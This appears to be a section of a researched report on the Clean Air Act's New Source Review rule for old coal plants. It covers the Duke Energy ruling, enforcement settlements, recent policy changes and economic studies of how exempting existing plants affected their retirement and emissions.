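Projecting a plant's use is more realistic than assuming it will run continuously, but it gives the owner a reason to forecast light use. At Port Washington, EPA could check the forecast against what the company had told state officials. This was useful because a company asking state regulators to approve an expensive renovation has a reason to predict heavy use.

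### Duke Energy and the two tests

The Supreme Court considered the difference between the hourly and annual tests in a case about Duke Energy, which ran 30 coal units at eight plants in North and South Carolina that had entered service between 1940 and 1975. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes so that the units would last longer and could run more hours each day. It did not apply for NSR permits, and the federal government sued in 2000, as part of a series of lawsuits against utilities that began in 1999.

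These were substantial projects. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* reports that replacing the tubes often cost several times what the unit had originally cost, although inflation presumably explains part of that. It also reports that a Duke representative told state regulators that units of this age and condition would historically have been scrapped. Both claims come from the petition by the environmental groups that took the case to the Supreme Court.

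The dispute closely resembled the example of the unit that runs 7,000 hours instead of 5,000. The government agreed that the work had not raised any unit's maximum hourly emissions, and based its case entirely on the extra hours. Duke answered that Congress had defined modification for NSR by referring to the NSPS definition, so EPA had to use the hourly test for both.

Some of the regulatory history supported Duke. EPA ran an early version of the NSR programme for areas with clean air before Congress created one by statute, and in 1974 EPA changed that early programme's definition of a modified source "to be consistent with" the NSPS. But the 1974 regulations did not mention an hourly rate, as Gremillion (2007) points out in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation*.

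Two lower courts ruled for Duke, for different reasons. The trial court noted that EPA's regulations did not treat longer hours as a change. It concluded that EPA had to assume the same number of hours before and after the work, so only a higher hourly rate could count as an increase in emissions. The appeals court held that because Congress had used one definition, EPA had to interpret it consistently.

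The Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's decision in April 2007. Justice David Souter wrote in the opinion that the same term can have different meanings in different parts of a law, even when those parts share a definition. Congress had added the reference to the NSPS in a technical amendment, and he found no sign that it had considered how EPA should measure emissions. EPA could therefore use different tests for the two programmes as long as each was a reasonable reading of the definition.

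Souter then held that EPA's NSR regulations clearly used an annual test, since they referred to tons per year and actual operating hours. The exception for longer hours meant only that running a plant for longer was not a change by itself. If new boiler tubes made the longer hours possible, the tubes were the change and the extra emissions counted. The appeals court had in effect struck down the regulations by reading an hourly test into them. Congress allowed challenges to the regulations' validity only in a different court, generally within 60 days of EPA issuing the rule.

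Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought that the explicit cross-reference to the NSPS required a single definition. He noted that EPA itself had proposed one in 2005. His reading is reasonable, but it does not show that the single test should be hourly. Congress wrote of an increase in the "amount" of a pollutant, a word that describes tons per year at least as naturally as pounds per hour.

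The Court allowed EPA to keep its annual test but did not require it to, and a later administration could try to change the regulations. Rabinowitsh therefore overstates the ruling in describing it as closing a loophole that Congress had left open for decades. The Court also did not decide whether Duke had needed permits. It sent the case back to the lower courts, where Duke could still try to argue that EPA was punishing it for work the agency had accepted for twenty years.

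## How was the modification rule enforced, and how did owners respond?

Duke Energy and the government settled in September 2015, about 15 years after the lawsuit began and 27 years after the earliest disputed boiler-tube project. EPA's *Coal-Fired Power Plant Enforcement* lists 31 settlements with coal plant owners between 2000 and 2015. Many of the cases took so long partly because NSR relied on owners to judge whether a repair was routine and to apply for a permit if they thought it wasn't, so EPA often had to investigate projects finished years earlier.

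### Little enforcement before 1998

Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, count only one prominent case against a power company before 1998, the dispute over Port Washington. They say the ruling strongly favoured the industry, whereas Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, say the court upheld EPA. Both are partly right, because EPA won on the NSPS but had to reconsider its decision on NSR. EPA's later actions did favour owners. In 1992 it let utilities exclude from their forecasts any extra emissions caused by growing demand for electricity, and in 1996 it proposed requiring permits for fewer projects.

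Parker and Blodgett reported in 2000 that few coal plants had ever received an NSR permit. This could have happened without any violations, because utilities had built very little. Units that opened between 1989 and 1998 made up only about 3% of coal capacity. But utilities were running their old plants harder. The average coal plant ran at 59.8% of capacity in 1989 and 68.7% in 1998, while burning about as much fuel per unit of electricity. Plants normally become less reliable with age, so Parker and Blodgett inferred that utilities found it worthwhile to spend more on maintenance. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the work needed a permit, since rising demand would also have made plants run longer.

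EPA's attitude changed in stages. The Cato Institute's *New Source Review* dates the change to 1994, when EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, reassigned responsibility for enforcing the programme. Utilities had clear warning by 1998, when EPA announced that owners appeared to be making substantial changes without reporting them, and that it had tentatively decided to end the allowance for growing demand. It also asked boiler manufacturers for information on every coal unit above 25 MW built since 1930, including any changes in operation since 1978.

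### The lawsuits of November 1999

On 3 November 1999 the Justice Department, acting for EPA, sued seven utilities in the Midwest and Southeast: American Electric Power (AEP), Cinergy, FirstEnergy, Illinois Power, Southern Indiana Gas & Electric, Southern Company and Tampa Electric. EPA also issued an order against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. By EPA's count, these actions covered 32 plants in ten states. Further lawsuits in 2000 brought the total to 46 plants, according to Keohane and colleagues.

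Some of the work dated to 1979. The government wanted the owners to install modern controls or close the plants, and to pay up to $27,500 for each day of violation. The companies claimed to be stunned. They argued that replacing worn boiler tubes and turbine blades was ordinary upkeep, and that EPA had radically changed the definition of routine maintenance. EPA answered that it was applying the same rule as before.

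Each side had a point. After Port Washington, owners knew that big renovations carried a legal risk. But for a decade EPA had taken almost no action against much smaller projects, so an owner could reasonably have concluded that EPA did not object to them.

### What the settlements required

Tampa Electric settled in February 2000, less than four months after the lawsuit. AEP took almost eight years, settling on the day its trial was due to start, and TVA took more than eleven years.

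| Settlement | Date | Coverage | Estimated cost of controls | Civil penalty | Environmental projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP | October 2007 | 16 plants | $4.6 billion (disputed) | $15 million | $60 million |
| Northern Indiana Public Service | January 2011 | 4 plants | $600 million | $3.5 million | $9.5 million |
| TVA | April 2011 | 11 plants | $3–5 billion | $10 million | $350 million |
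| All 22 coal-plant settlements to June 2011 | | 226 units | Over $16.6 billion | Over $80 million | Over $618 million |

The AEP figures come from EPA's *American Electric Power Service Corporation* (2007), and the rest come from *NSR Enforcement Initiative* (Fried, 2011), a presentation by an EPA official.

The AEP settlement was the largest of its kind. The government had accused AEP of modifying nine plants, but the company agreed to limits on sixteen. It was to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions from 828,000 tons in 2006 to 174,000 tons a year by 2018, and their nitrogen oxides from 231,000 tons to 72,000 by 2016. AEP admitted no violation. The International Business Times' *Clean air settlement to cost AEP over $4.6 bln* reported that AEP's spokesman disputed the estimated cost of $4.6 billion. The ABA Journal's *DOJ Cuts Billion $$ Emissions Deal* reported that the New York Times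 put the cost at $1.6 billion because the larger figure appeared to include projects AEP had already completed or announced. If so, AEP would have made some of the promised cuts without a settlement.

TVA agreed to add controls to, convert or close 92% of its coal capacity between 2012 and 2018. It chose to close 18 of its 59 units, which suggests that modern controls would have cost more than some old plants were worth.

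A settlement also had to keep a cleanup at one plant from allowing more pollution at another. Since 1995 the largest coal plants had needed a tradable allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide, so a company that cleaned up one plant could sell its spare allowances to another company, which could then emit more. Parker and Blodgett had warned of this in 2000. Alabama Power's 2006 settlement required the company to install a scrubber on one unit of its Miller plant by the end of 2011 and remove 95% of the sulphur dioxide. To prevent such a transfer, the company also had to give up $4.9 million worth of allowances and could not sell the plant's surplus to other companies, according to EPA (2024).

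The settlements probably reduced pollution. *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (Krumholz 2019) finds that they cut emissions substantially, improved local air quality and reduced deaths from heart and lung disease. About a third of the country's coal plants eventually came under a settlement. Krumholz also finds suggestive evidence that electricity prices rose afterwards where regulators set them, so customers probably bore much of the cost.

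The settlements look weaker as a deterrent. The civil penalties to June 2011 came to about 0.5% of the cost of the controls, so owners who settled paid mainly for equipment that, in the government's view, they should have installed years earlier. For an owner that should have spent $300 million on controls and could earn 5% a year on the money, waiting ten years would be worth about $116 million, before counting the running costs it would avoid. The 22 settlements averaged about $32 million each in penalties and environmental projects combined. An owner who expected those terms would often have saved money by breaking the rule and waiting.

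Selling a plant could also free both the buyer and the seller from the obligation in court. In 2009 the government sued Midwest Generation over work at seven plants around Chicago that it had bought from Commonwealth Edison. The court held that Midwest Generation was not liable for Commonwealth Edison's failure to get permits before the sale. It then dismissed the claim against Commonwealth Edison because that company could no longer install controls at plants it had sold.

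In 2011 another court ruled for Alabama Power on three projects, finding that EPA's method of estimating emissions was valid only for units that ran almost continuously at full capacity. An appeals court revived the case in 2013. By June 2011 EPA had closed its investigations of 81 units, about 7% of coal capacity, without requiring any changes.

EPA won the right to ask owners about work before it began. Xcel Energy, a Minnesota utility, refused in 2009 to provide information on its future projects, and a court ruled the next year that EPA could require two years' worth. The ruling made it easier to catch a modification before construction, when an owner can still change the design or decide to retire the plant.

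### The 20% rule

While the Justice Department pursued these cases, the administration of George W. Bush tried to make the rule more lenient. In 2002 EPA reported to the president that NSR discouraged some projects that would have saved fuel. In August 2003 the agency issued a rule that treated replacing equipment with an equivalent as routine if the work cost no more than 20% of the cost of replacing the whole unit. The owner of a unit that would cost $200 million to replace could spend up to $40 million on such a project without an NSR permit, even if the plant then ran for more hours and emitted more.

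A fixed percentage would have given owners the certainty that the five factors lacked, but EPA set it very high. By EPA's annualised figures, even the Port Washington renovation had cost only about 15% as much as a new plant. Bushnell and Wolfram concluded that the rule effectively removed the risk that NSR would require an existing plant to add controls.

New York and other states challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules. The court suspended the rule in December 2003, before it took effect, and struck it down in *New York v. EPA* in March 2006. Like Judge Cudahy in the Port Washington case, the judges relied on the words "any physical change" and held that EPA could not exempt large and expensive changes that increase emissions. EPA could still exempt trivial work, but Congress would have to change the law before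 EPA could set a threshold anywhere near 20%.

The administration's two policies sometimes conflicted. When Duke won in the lower courts, the government opposed Supreme Court review of a case it had brought. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Landmark Carolina coal plant pollution case settles* says that environmental groups obtained the review despite the government's objections, and that the Court's decision led to major settlements in similar cases. The Fund was one of those groups and has reason to emphasise its own role, but AEP did settle six months after the ruling.

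### Who may question an owner's forecast

After 2006, the dispute shifted from the size of a project to the owner's forecast of its emissions. In 2010 Detroit Edison, a subsidiary of DTE Energy, spent about $65 million overhauling a coal unit at Monroe, Michigan. The company predicted that emissions would rise but attributed the increase to growing demand, so it did not apply for an NSR permit. The government sued within months.

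The trial court dismissed the case because emissions had not risen. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, reversed in 2013. Owners have to decide before they start work whether they need a permit, so the court held that EPA could sue over a forecast that did not follow EPA's regulations, without waiting to see whether emissions rose. It also said that EPA could not require owners to get their forecasts approved in advance.

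The trial court ruled for DTE a second time, and in 2017 the Sixth Circuit again reversed, although the judges disagreed about the reasons. The lead opinion considered it irrelevant that emissions still had not risen, because DTE could have kept them low while the lawsuit was pending. The parties settled in 2020.

In December 2017 EPA gave up most of the power it had won when it announced that it would generally not "second-guess" an owner's forecast. The case for this policy is that plants measure their emissions, so EPA can act later if the forecast is wrong. But by then the owner has finished the work and has a strong argument that rebuilding the plant would be wasteful. EPA would also have to show that the work, not demand, caused the increase in emissions.

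### Looser rules and a large penalty since 2025

EPA restored the forecast policy on 15 September 2025, according to the National Law Review (2026). Three days later it ended a policy that let it treat a restarted plant as a new source if it had judged the plant permanently shut down. Restarting a plant now requires an NSR permit only if the owner also makes a major modification, so an exempt plant can stay closed for years without losing its exemption.

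On 28 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a 2020 rule on how owners add up a project's emissions. If a project raises sulphur dioxide from one boiler by 100 tons a year and lowers it from another by 70, counting only the increase at the first stage of the calculation puts the project over the 40-ton threshold, and it must go on to a wider review of changes at the plant. The 2020 rule lets the owner subtract the 70 tons at the first stage, which leaves the project at 30 tons, below the threshold. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Eased Emissions Accounting Mandates in Permit Review* (2026) reports that EPA proposed revising the rule under President Biden but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The court left open challenges to particular projects in which the reductions and increases happen too far apart.

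In September 2026 EPA also limited later challenges to NSR decisions. Opponents had used reviews of a plant's separate operating permit to reopen those decisions. From 26 October they generally cannot do so if the public could comment on the original NSR permit and challenge it in court. They can still raise the issue where the owner never got an NSR permit, which is the usual complaint about old coal plants. A House committee has also approved a bill, H.R. 161, that would change the definition of a modification.

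In January 2025 EPA called the coal-fired power industry a "national enforcement priority" on its website, but it had removed the phrase by February 2026.

Yet the government won one of its largest penalties under the Clean Air Act that same month. The defendant, EES Coke Battery, is another DTE subsidiary and makes coke for steel mills near Detroit. In 2014 it obtained changes to its state permit, and by 2018 it was emitting over 3,200 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, up from a baseline of under 2,100. The court found that the companies had saved about $70 million by not complying, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. The court ordered them to pay $100 million and apply for NSR permits within 250 days. They must also provide $20 million for local air-quality projects.

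Unlike most of the coal settlements, this judgment probably cost the owner more than it had saved by delaying. The court also held the parent company, DTE Energy, liable because it closely controlled the plant. Sidley's *Parent Company Liability Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes this as the first use of the Supreme Court's test for parent companies in a case about a source under the Act. DTE said it would appeal, according to Planet Detroit, a local news site.

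The case is compatible with EPA's more trusting policy on forecasts because the government did not have to rely on a prediction. It could point to an increase of more than 1,100 tons that had already happened. But the plant had polluted for years before the court ordered it to apply for permits.

### Emissions fell where owners feared a lawsuit

Keohane and colleagues used the events of 1998–2000 to measure how owners react to the threat of enforcement. They first estimated how likely the government was to sue over each of 249 coal plants, based on the plant's record from 1985 to 1997. A lawsuit was more likely if the plant was older, it belonged to a large company, its emissions had risen sharply, or its owner had invested heavily in it.

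They then compared monthly sulphur dioxide emissions before and after October 1998, when the industry was expecting EPA to act. They adjusted for how much electricity each plant produced, for lasting differences between plants and for changes that affected every plant in a given month. The comparison covered only plants that had been in the allowance market since 1995, most of which were old and dirty.

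Emissions fell by about 10% for each additional 28 percentage points (one standard deviation) in a plant's risk of a lawsuit. They fell by about 33% at a plant whose owner was almost certain to face a lawsuit. The same estimate implies a fall of about 3% at the median plant, where the risk was 7%. After the government named a plant in a lawsuit, its emissions averaged 18% below their level before October 1998. Keohane and colleagues found no significant effect when they repeated the test using all of 1997 or 1998 as the period of threat, which makes it less likely that the result reflects an earlier trend.

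Owners of plants at risk of a lawsuit switched to coal with less sulphur and probably also ran the plants less. This seems to have made them less likely to be sued, because the government was more likely to sue over plants whose emissions had risen in the year before the lawsuits. But an owner can easily switch back to dirtier coal, and a company that used fewer emission allowances could sell the rest or save them for later. The threat of a lawsuit therefore reduced pollution near the plants at risk, but may have reduced the national total by much less.

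### Owners also invested less

Bushnell and Wolfram studied the opposite danger, that strict enforcement would stop owners from maintaining and improving old plants. They compared coal plants with and without scrubbers. Both groups faced the same fuel and electricity markets, but owners with scrubbers had much less to lose from a lawsuit because they had already bought the most expensive equipment that NSR would require. The study's period of strict enforcement ran from 1998 to 2002. By the end of that period, the Bush administration had signalled that it would relax the rules.

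Owners of plants without scrubbers cut capital spending more than owners of plants with them. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), the final version of the study, confirms that result but finds no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. The 2006 draft also found no loss of fuel efficiency. One weakness is that units with scrubbers tended to be younger and larger, though the draft also compared units of similar age and size to try to allow for this.

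The result on emissions appears to conflict with the 10% fall that Keohane and colleagues found, but both studies may be right. Most plants faced a low risk of a lawsuit and so would have cut their emissions only slightly. A comparison of all plants without scrubbers to all plants with them could easily miss such a small average change.

The National Coal Council, an industry group, had called NSR the greatest barrier to improving efficiency at existing plants. Bushnell and Wolfram's findings only partly support that claim. Owners held back investment, but the plants did not become measurably less efficient within about five years. Some of the cancelled projects may have been the life extensions that NSR was supposed to discourage. Any loss of efficiency may also have taken longer to appear, since a boiler can run for years after its owner postpones a major repair.

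There is similar evidence from manufacturing. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), as summarised by Bushnell and Wolfram, studied factories in New York State between 1980 and 1990. They found that owners were less likely to modify factories in areas that failed the air-quality standards, where NSR is stricter, but they found little effect on closures. If NSR caused this difference, the permit requirement discouraged modifications long before the lawsuits of 1999, and owners who avoided modifying a factory mostly kept running it unchanged.

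The rule can therefore fail in two ways. Before 1998, an owner could rebuild an old coal plant with little risk of a lawsuit and run it for decades more. Once EPA enforced the rule, owners also had to worry that fuel-saving projects would trigger it. In 2000, for example, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would make two units more efficient and reliable. EPA decided this would be a major modification because more reliable units could run longer and emit more.

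The company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its previous level. This was a sensible compromise, because the plant could use the new blades to burn less coal per unit of electricity, but not to produce more. But the company gave up the extra sales that would have helped pay for the blades, and another owner offered the same terms might have kept its old ones.

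## Did the exemption keep old plants running?

The exemption probably did keep old plants running. The most thorough study finds that exempt coal boilers closed much less often, and ran for more hours each year, than they would have under NSR. The exemption left the air dirtier than it would have been under equal standards for every plant, but there is little evidence that it made sulphur dioxide pollution worse than it would have been with no national standards at all.

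### Why an owner would wait

Suppose an old plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run today, and wear raises that by $1 each year. A replacement costs $40 per MWh, counting construction as well as fuel and labour, or $50 if it has modern pollution controls. The owner replaces the old plant once running it costs as much as replacing it.

| Rule | Cost of the old plant after *t* years | Cost of a replacement | Year of replacement |
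|---|---|---|---|
| No controls required | $30 + *t* | $40 | 10 |
| Controls on new plants only | $30 + *t* | $50 | 20 |
| Controls on every plant, costing $12 at the old one | $42 + *t* | $50 | 8 |

Requiring controls only on new plants extends the old plant's remaining life from ten years to twenty. Economists call this effect new source bias. Stricter rules for new facilities give old ones an advantage, so owners put off replacing them.

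The length of the delay depends on how fast the old plant wears out. If wear added only 50 cents a year, the owner would replace the plant in year 20 without a rule, but in year 40 if only new plants needed controls. Stavins (2005) warns in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that the problem is worst for power plants and buildings because they deteriorate slowly.

New source bias can also help a company that has no plans to build anything. Stavins uses a model from a 1988 paper by Maloney and Brady, in which a company runs a machine until its yearly maintenance cost rises to equal the net revenue it earns. Companies buy a new machine only if its net revenue minus maintenance, added up over the machine's life and discounted for interest, covers the purchase price. If pollution controls raise that price, companies wait to buy until net revenue has risen enough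 to cover it. The higher net revenue also pays for more years of maintenance on old machines, so their owners retire them later. Owners also have a reason to spend more on maintenance throughout a machine's life.

The last row of the table depends more on the numbers chosen. The owner replaces the plant in year 8, earlier than with no rule, only because controls cost $2 more at the old plant than at the new one. If they cost $6 at the old plant, the owner would wait until year 14. The row also assumes that closing the plant would save the whole $12. If $8 of that repays the price of a scrubber the owner has already bought, closing saves only the other $4, and the plant is worth running until year 16. Strict rules for old plants can therefore lead some owners to close early while giving others, who have already paid for the equipment, a reason to keep their plants running.

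The exemption kept this plant running ten years longer than it would have run with no rule, and twelve years longer than if every plant had been required to install controls. Studies of the Clean Air Act differ in which of these comparisons they make.

### Exempt boilers closed less often and ran for more hours

More than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the exemption kept them open, since the return to coal in the 1970s would have prolonged the lives of many of them under any rule. Measuring the exemption's effect requires comparing them with similar boilers that did not have it.

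Bialek and colleagues compared coal boilers that were exempt when NSR took effect with boilers that had to comply from the start. Their data, described in a 2022 working paper, cover 1,238 boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017. Owners retired 542 of them in that time.

No complete federal list showed which boilers were exempt. Large utility boilers were exempt if construction had begun before 18 September 1978, so the researchers looked up when construction began on those that opened between 1981 and 1988, sometimes by contacting the plants. Industrial and commercial boilers came under the rules later, in 1984 or 1989 depending on their size, so the sample includes some exempt and non-exempt boilers that opened at about the same time. This helps separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age.

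Congress passed the amendments in August 1977, about thirteen months before the cut-off for utility boilers, so some owners might have tried to start construction early to get the exemption. The researchers think few managed this, because a coal boiler needs years of planning and approvals, but they lacked the data to check.

The study classified each boiler by its original status, even if it later lost the exemption. Owners choose whether to modify their boilers, and those with the most to gain from an upgrade are the most likely to do so, so reclassifying their boilers would have distorted the comparison. Between 1999 and 2015, 275 boilers lost the exemption through settlements. The estimates therefore average over boilers that kept the exemption and boilers that lost it, and may understate its value to those that kept it.

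State rules were another complication, because an exempt boiler in a strict state might have needed expensive controls anyway. The researchers built a database of state sulphur dioxide limits going back to 1970, which they believe no earlier study had included. They assigned each boiler the stricter of its state limit and any NSPS limit that applied. They left out California, Maine, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where the rules were too complicated or did not follow county lines. The omission matters because Ohio and Pennsylvania burned a great deal of coal.

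They also adjusted for each boiler's age, size and type of owner, the price of emission allowances, growth in electricity demand and the price of gas relative to coal. The sulphur content of a boiler's coal can influence the decision to retire it, but it can also result from that decision, because an owner who plans to close a boiler soon may buy cleaner coal instead of a scrubber. They therefore used the sulphur content predicted from the coal mined nearby, which the owner does not control.

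In the version Bialek and colleagues published in 2025, the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a 60% reduction. If the 60% is relative to the rate without the exemption, about 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year instead of 4%. At those rates, 72 of every 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years with the exemption, compared with 44 without it.

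Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13% of all the hours in a year. This is probably because they cost less to run, and utilities and grid operators generally use the cheapest plants first. Only a small part of the saving came from not having to power a scrubber. In the 2022 analysis, exempt boilers delivered a few tenths of a percentage point more of their electricity to the grid than other boilers of the same age and size, far too little to explain the extra hours. A 1993 study by Stanton also found that owners ran exempt plants more than plants under the NSPS or NSR.

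The 2022 results mostly fit this explanation. The exemption had less effect where state limits were strict, as expected if it saved owners less there. It also added fewer operating hours at large boilers, which already ran most of the time. The effect on hours stayed at about 1,000 a year until around 2010, after which it was no longer statistically significant.

Exempt boilers had no survival advantage in counties that failed the air-quality standards, even though NSR was strictest there and an exemption should have helped most. The researchers suggest that state officials and the public put more pressure on old plants where the air was bad. The evidence is thin, because only about 7% of the exempt boilers and 1% of the others were in such counties.

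### Age makes the comparison difficult

Without the statistical adjustments, the data point the other way. The 2022 paper gives these averages:

| | Exempt boilers | Boilers under NSR |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,030 | 192 |
| Age | 37 years | 12 years |
| Capacity | 251 MW | 497 MW |
| Share retired | 51% | 14% |
| Hours run per year | 6,072 | 7,104 |
| Sulphur dioxide per million Btu | 1.03 lb | 0.35 lb |

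In the raw figures, exempt boilers retired more often and ran less than the others, as would be expected given that they were on average 25 years older and half the size. Of the findings, only the difference in emissions is visible in those figures. The findings on retirement and hours depend on how well the researchers removed the effects of age and size.

Bialek and colleagues argue that any remaining error probably makes the effect look too small. Coal boilers became more efficient over time, so newer ones should have lasted longer than older ones for reasons that adjusting for age would not fully capture. But the effect could also look too large, because the exempt group may contain some unusually durable boilers. A boiler from the 1940s that was still running in 1985, when the data begin, had already outlasted the weaker boilers of its generation.

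Comparing boilers of different generations is a simpler check that avoids some of these problems. Among boilers that opened through 1982, nearly all of them exempt, each newer group was more likely to have survived to 2014 than the one before. The survival rate was slightly lower for those that opened between 1983 and 1992, most of which came under NSR. Younger boilers ought to survive more often, so the drop suggests that NSR shortened the lives of the boilers it covered or that the exemption lengthened the lives of the older ones.

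The researchers repeated their analysis using only boilers that opened between 1972 and 1994, which are closer in age and technology. This test accounts best for age, but it gives the weakest support for an effect of the exemption. For a 250 MW boiler in an area that met the air-quality standards, with no state limit or NSPS to meet, their coefficients imply about 670 extra operating hours a year, compared with about 2,000 in the full sample. They found no clear difference in emission rates, and too few of these boilers had retired to test the effect on survival. The researchers think the smaller results may come from mistakes in classifying boilers, which matter more in a narrow sample.

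These checks come from the working paper, and the estimates have since changed. The 2022 version put the effect at 1.5 percentage points and 787 hours. Bialek and colleagues were still presenting 1.5 points and about 700 hours in February 2023, while revising the paper for the journal that published it, so the larger figures date from late in the review process. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but the increase from 1.5 to 2.4 points during revision shows that the estimate is sensitive to the choice of method or data. The evidence that the exemption delayed retirement is good, but 2.4 points is only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

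### Other industries and other countries

Earlier research mostly measured whether plants were older where environmental regulation was stricter. Maloney and Brady in 1988, and Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue in 1993, both found that they were. According to Bialek and colleagues, people often cite these papers as proof that exemptions delayed retirement, but both measured strictness by the spending of each state's air-quality agency. A state with many old, dirty plants might spend more on air quality because of them, which would produce the same correlation without any new source bias.

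In a 2020 paper on coal plants, Coysh and co-authors compared countries and found that plants were significantly older when they retired where the gap between the rules for new and old plants was wider. Comparing countries is useful because the Clean Air Act applied across the whole United States, so a purely American study has no place without the exemption to use as a comparison. But countries also differ in their fuel supplies, electricity markets and politics, and it is hard to adjust for all of these.

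In 1999 Levinson compared commercial printers and paint manufacturers in states that exempted existing factories from their rules with those in states that did not. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) reports that Levinson found no significant difference in the age of the equipment.

Levinson's result is consistent with the findings on coal, because the delay depends on how much the controls cost compared with how quickly the old equipment becomes more expensive to run. In the invented example, if controls had added only $1 to the $40 replacement, the owner would have waited one extra year, which a researcher could easily miss. Scrubbers are unusually expensive and coal boilers last unusually long, so new source bias should be larger for coal plants than for most other things that legislators exempt.

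### Some old plants lost output under the Act

States could still regulate plants that were exempt from the national standards. In *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) collected records on nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the country, digitising many of the records from old federal volumes. They compared coal plants in counties that met the air-quality standards with coal plants in counties that failed them, where state and local regulators pressed owners to cut pollution.

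Failing the standards reduced a plant's productivity by 16%, meaning it produced less electricity from the same fuel, labour and equipment. Only plants built before 1963 suffered these losses. Kizielewicz, in *New Study Looks at Effects of Clean Air Act on Power Plants*, a Carnegie Mellon University summary of the study's first version, reports that their output also fell and that the losses persisted. The effects on plants that opened between 1963 and 1971 were small and statistically insignificant.

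Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to what utilities expected. The 1963 Act led to almost no enforcement, but it gave the federal government authority to control air pollution, so companies had reason to expect stricter rules. Utilities began building taller smokestacks, installing equipment to catch soot, and designing some plants so that they could add sulphur controls later. They also became less likely to build in counties with pollution monitors. By 1970, only the newer plants could adapt at little cost.

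This finding need not conflict with the idea that the Act favoured old plants. Clay and colleagues compared old plants in dirty counties with old plants in clean ones, and nearly all of them were exempt from the national standards. Their results therefore measure the pressure from state plans rather than the effect of the exemption. An old plant could lose output under the Act and still lose less than if Congress had also required it to install a scrubber. The finding also helps explain why exempt boilers in dirty counties had no survival advantage in the 2022 study of retirements.

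Clay and colleagues also show that new source bias did not stop new plants from replacing old ones. They calculate that the Act shifted output from older plants to those that opened after 1972, which offset about half of the lost productivity. The remaining loss was about 2% across the industry, or $2.3 billion a year in 2020 dollars. Exempting old plants may still have slowed their replacement.

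### Longer lives did not always mean more pollution

To see how a longer life affects pollution, suppose the old plant in the invented example emits 10 lb of sulphur dioxide per MWh. A new plant producing the same amount of electricity emits 6 lb per MWh without controls and 1 lb with them.

With no rule, the owner replaces the old plant in year 10 and emissions fall to 6 lb. If only new plants must have controls, emissions stay at 10 lb until year 20 and then fall to 1 lb. The rule therefore increases pollution from year 10 to year 20, and the later reductions do not offset that increase until year 28. If every plant had to have controls, emissions would fall to about 1 lb at the start.

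The ten bad years occur only because the new plant would have been cleaner than the old one even without a rule. If an uncontrolled new plant also emitted 10 lb, delaying its construction would do no harm. Stavins states the condition that new plants would be cleaner anyway, and considers it typical of environmental regulation. For sulphur dioxide, whether a new plant would be cleaner depends largely on its fuel. A new coal plant without a scrubber would emit nearly as much as an old one burning the same coal, but a new gas plant would emit almost none.

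Pollution from cars apparently did rise. Emission standards for new cars raise their price, which increases demand for used ones. An owner scraps a broken car if the repair costs more than it would add to the car's value. If a car is worth $1,000 in working order and $200 as scrap, a repair adds $800, so an owner facing a $900 repair scraps it. If stricter rules for new cars raise its value in working order to $1,200, the repair adds $1,000 and the owner keeps the car. Gruenspecht's research in the early 1980s found that tighter standards increased total car emissions in the short term for this reason.

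Heutel tested whether the same thing happened with power plants, using a computer model of boiler owners' decisions. Each year an owner decides whether to replace a boiler and what fuel the new one will burn, whether to add a scrubber or buy low-sulphur coal, and how much fuel to burn. A replacement boiler is not exempt. Heutel represented the NSPS as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel that owners do not pay on exempt boilers, and fitted the model to the choices that the owners of about 1,800 coal, oil and gas boilers made between 1985 and 1995. The model could then estimate what they would have done under different rules.

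When Heutel tightened the standards for new plants in his model and kept the exemption, owners built fewer new boilers, as the theory of new source bias predicts, but pollution did not rise. When he loosened the standards, owners built more boilers and pollution increased, because the additional boilers burned coal, which was dirtier than the oil and gas other boilers used. Nelson and his co-authors also found older plants under stricter regulation but no link between a plant's age and its emission rate. For power plants, then, the evidence supports a delay in replacement but not the perverse rise in pollution that Gruenspecht found for cars.

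Ending the exemption had a much larger effect in Heutel's simulation. If Congress had ended it in 1985, emissions in 1995 would have been 60% lower, mainly because 87% of the boilers were exempt from the NSPS in 1985 and removing the exemption would have applied the standards to most of the industry at once. The exact size of the reduction depends on how well a tax represents the standards. The model also leaves out any inventions that stricter rules might have prompted, so it may understate the reduction.

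Biewald and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1998. They estimated that holding every coal plant to the standards for new ones would cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by about 75% but close few plants. The exemption was saving owners roughly $9 billion a year, but most would have paid for the controls if required to. If that is right, most of the extra pollution came from old plants running without modern controls, and much less came from plants staying open longer.

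This may be consistent with the finding on retirements, because a difference of 2.4 percentage points a year would mean few additional closures in any one year but many over two decades.

The 2022 paper by Bialek and colleagues can be used to roughly compare the importance of the two effects. They divided the extra pollution into three parts: exempt boilers ran for more hours, more of them survived, and each emitted more per hour than it would have under NSR. For the first two, they counted only emissions beyond what a boiler under NSR would have produced while generating the same electricity. In total, they estimated that about 500 exempt boilers emitted 1.6 million more tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998 than they would have under NSR, out of 5.2 million tons.

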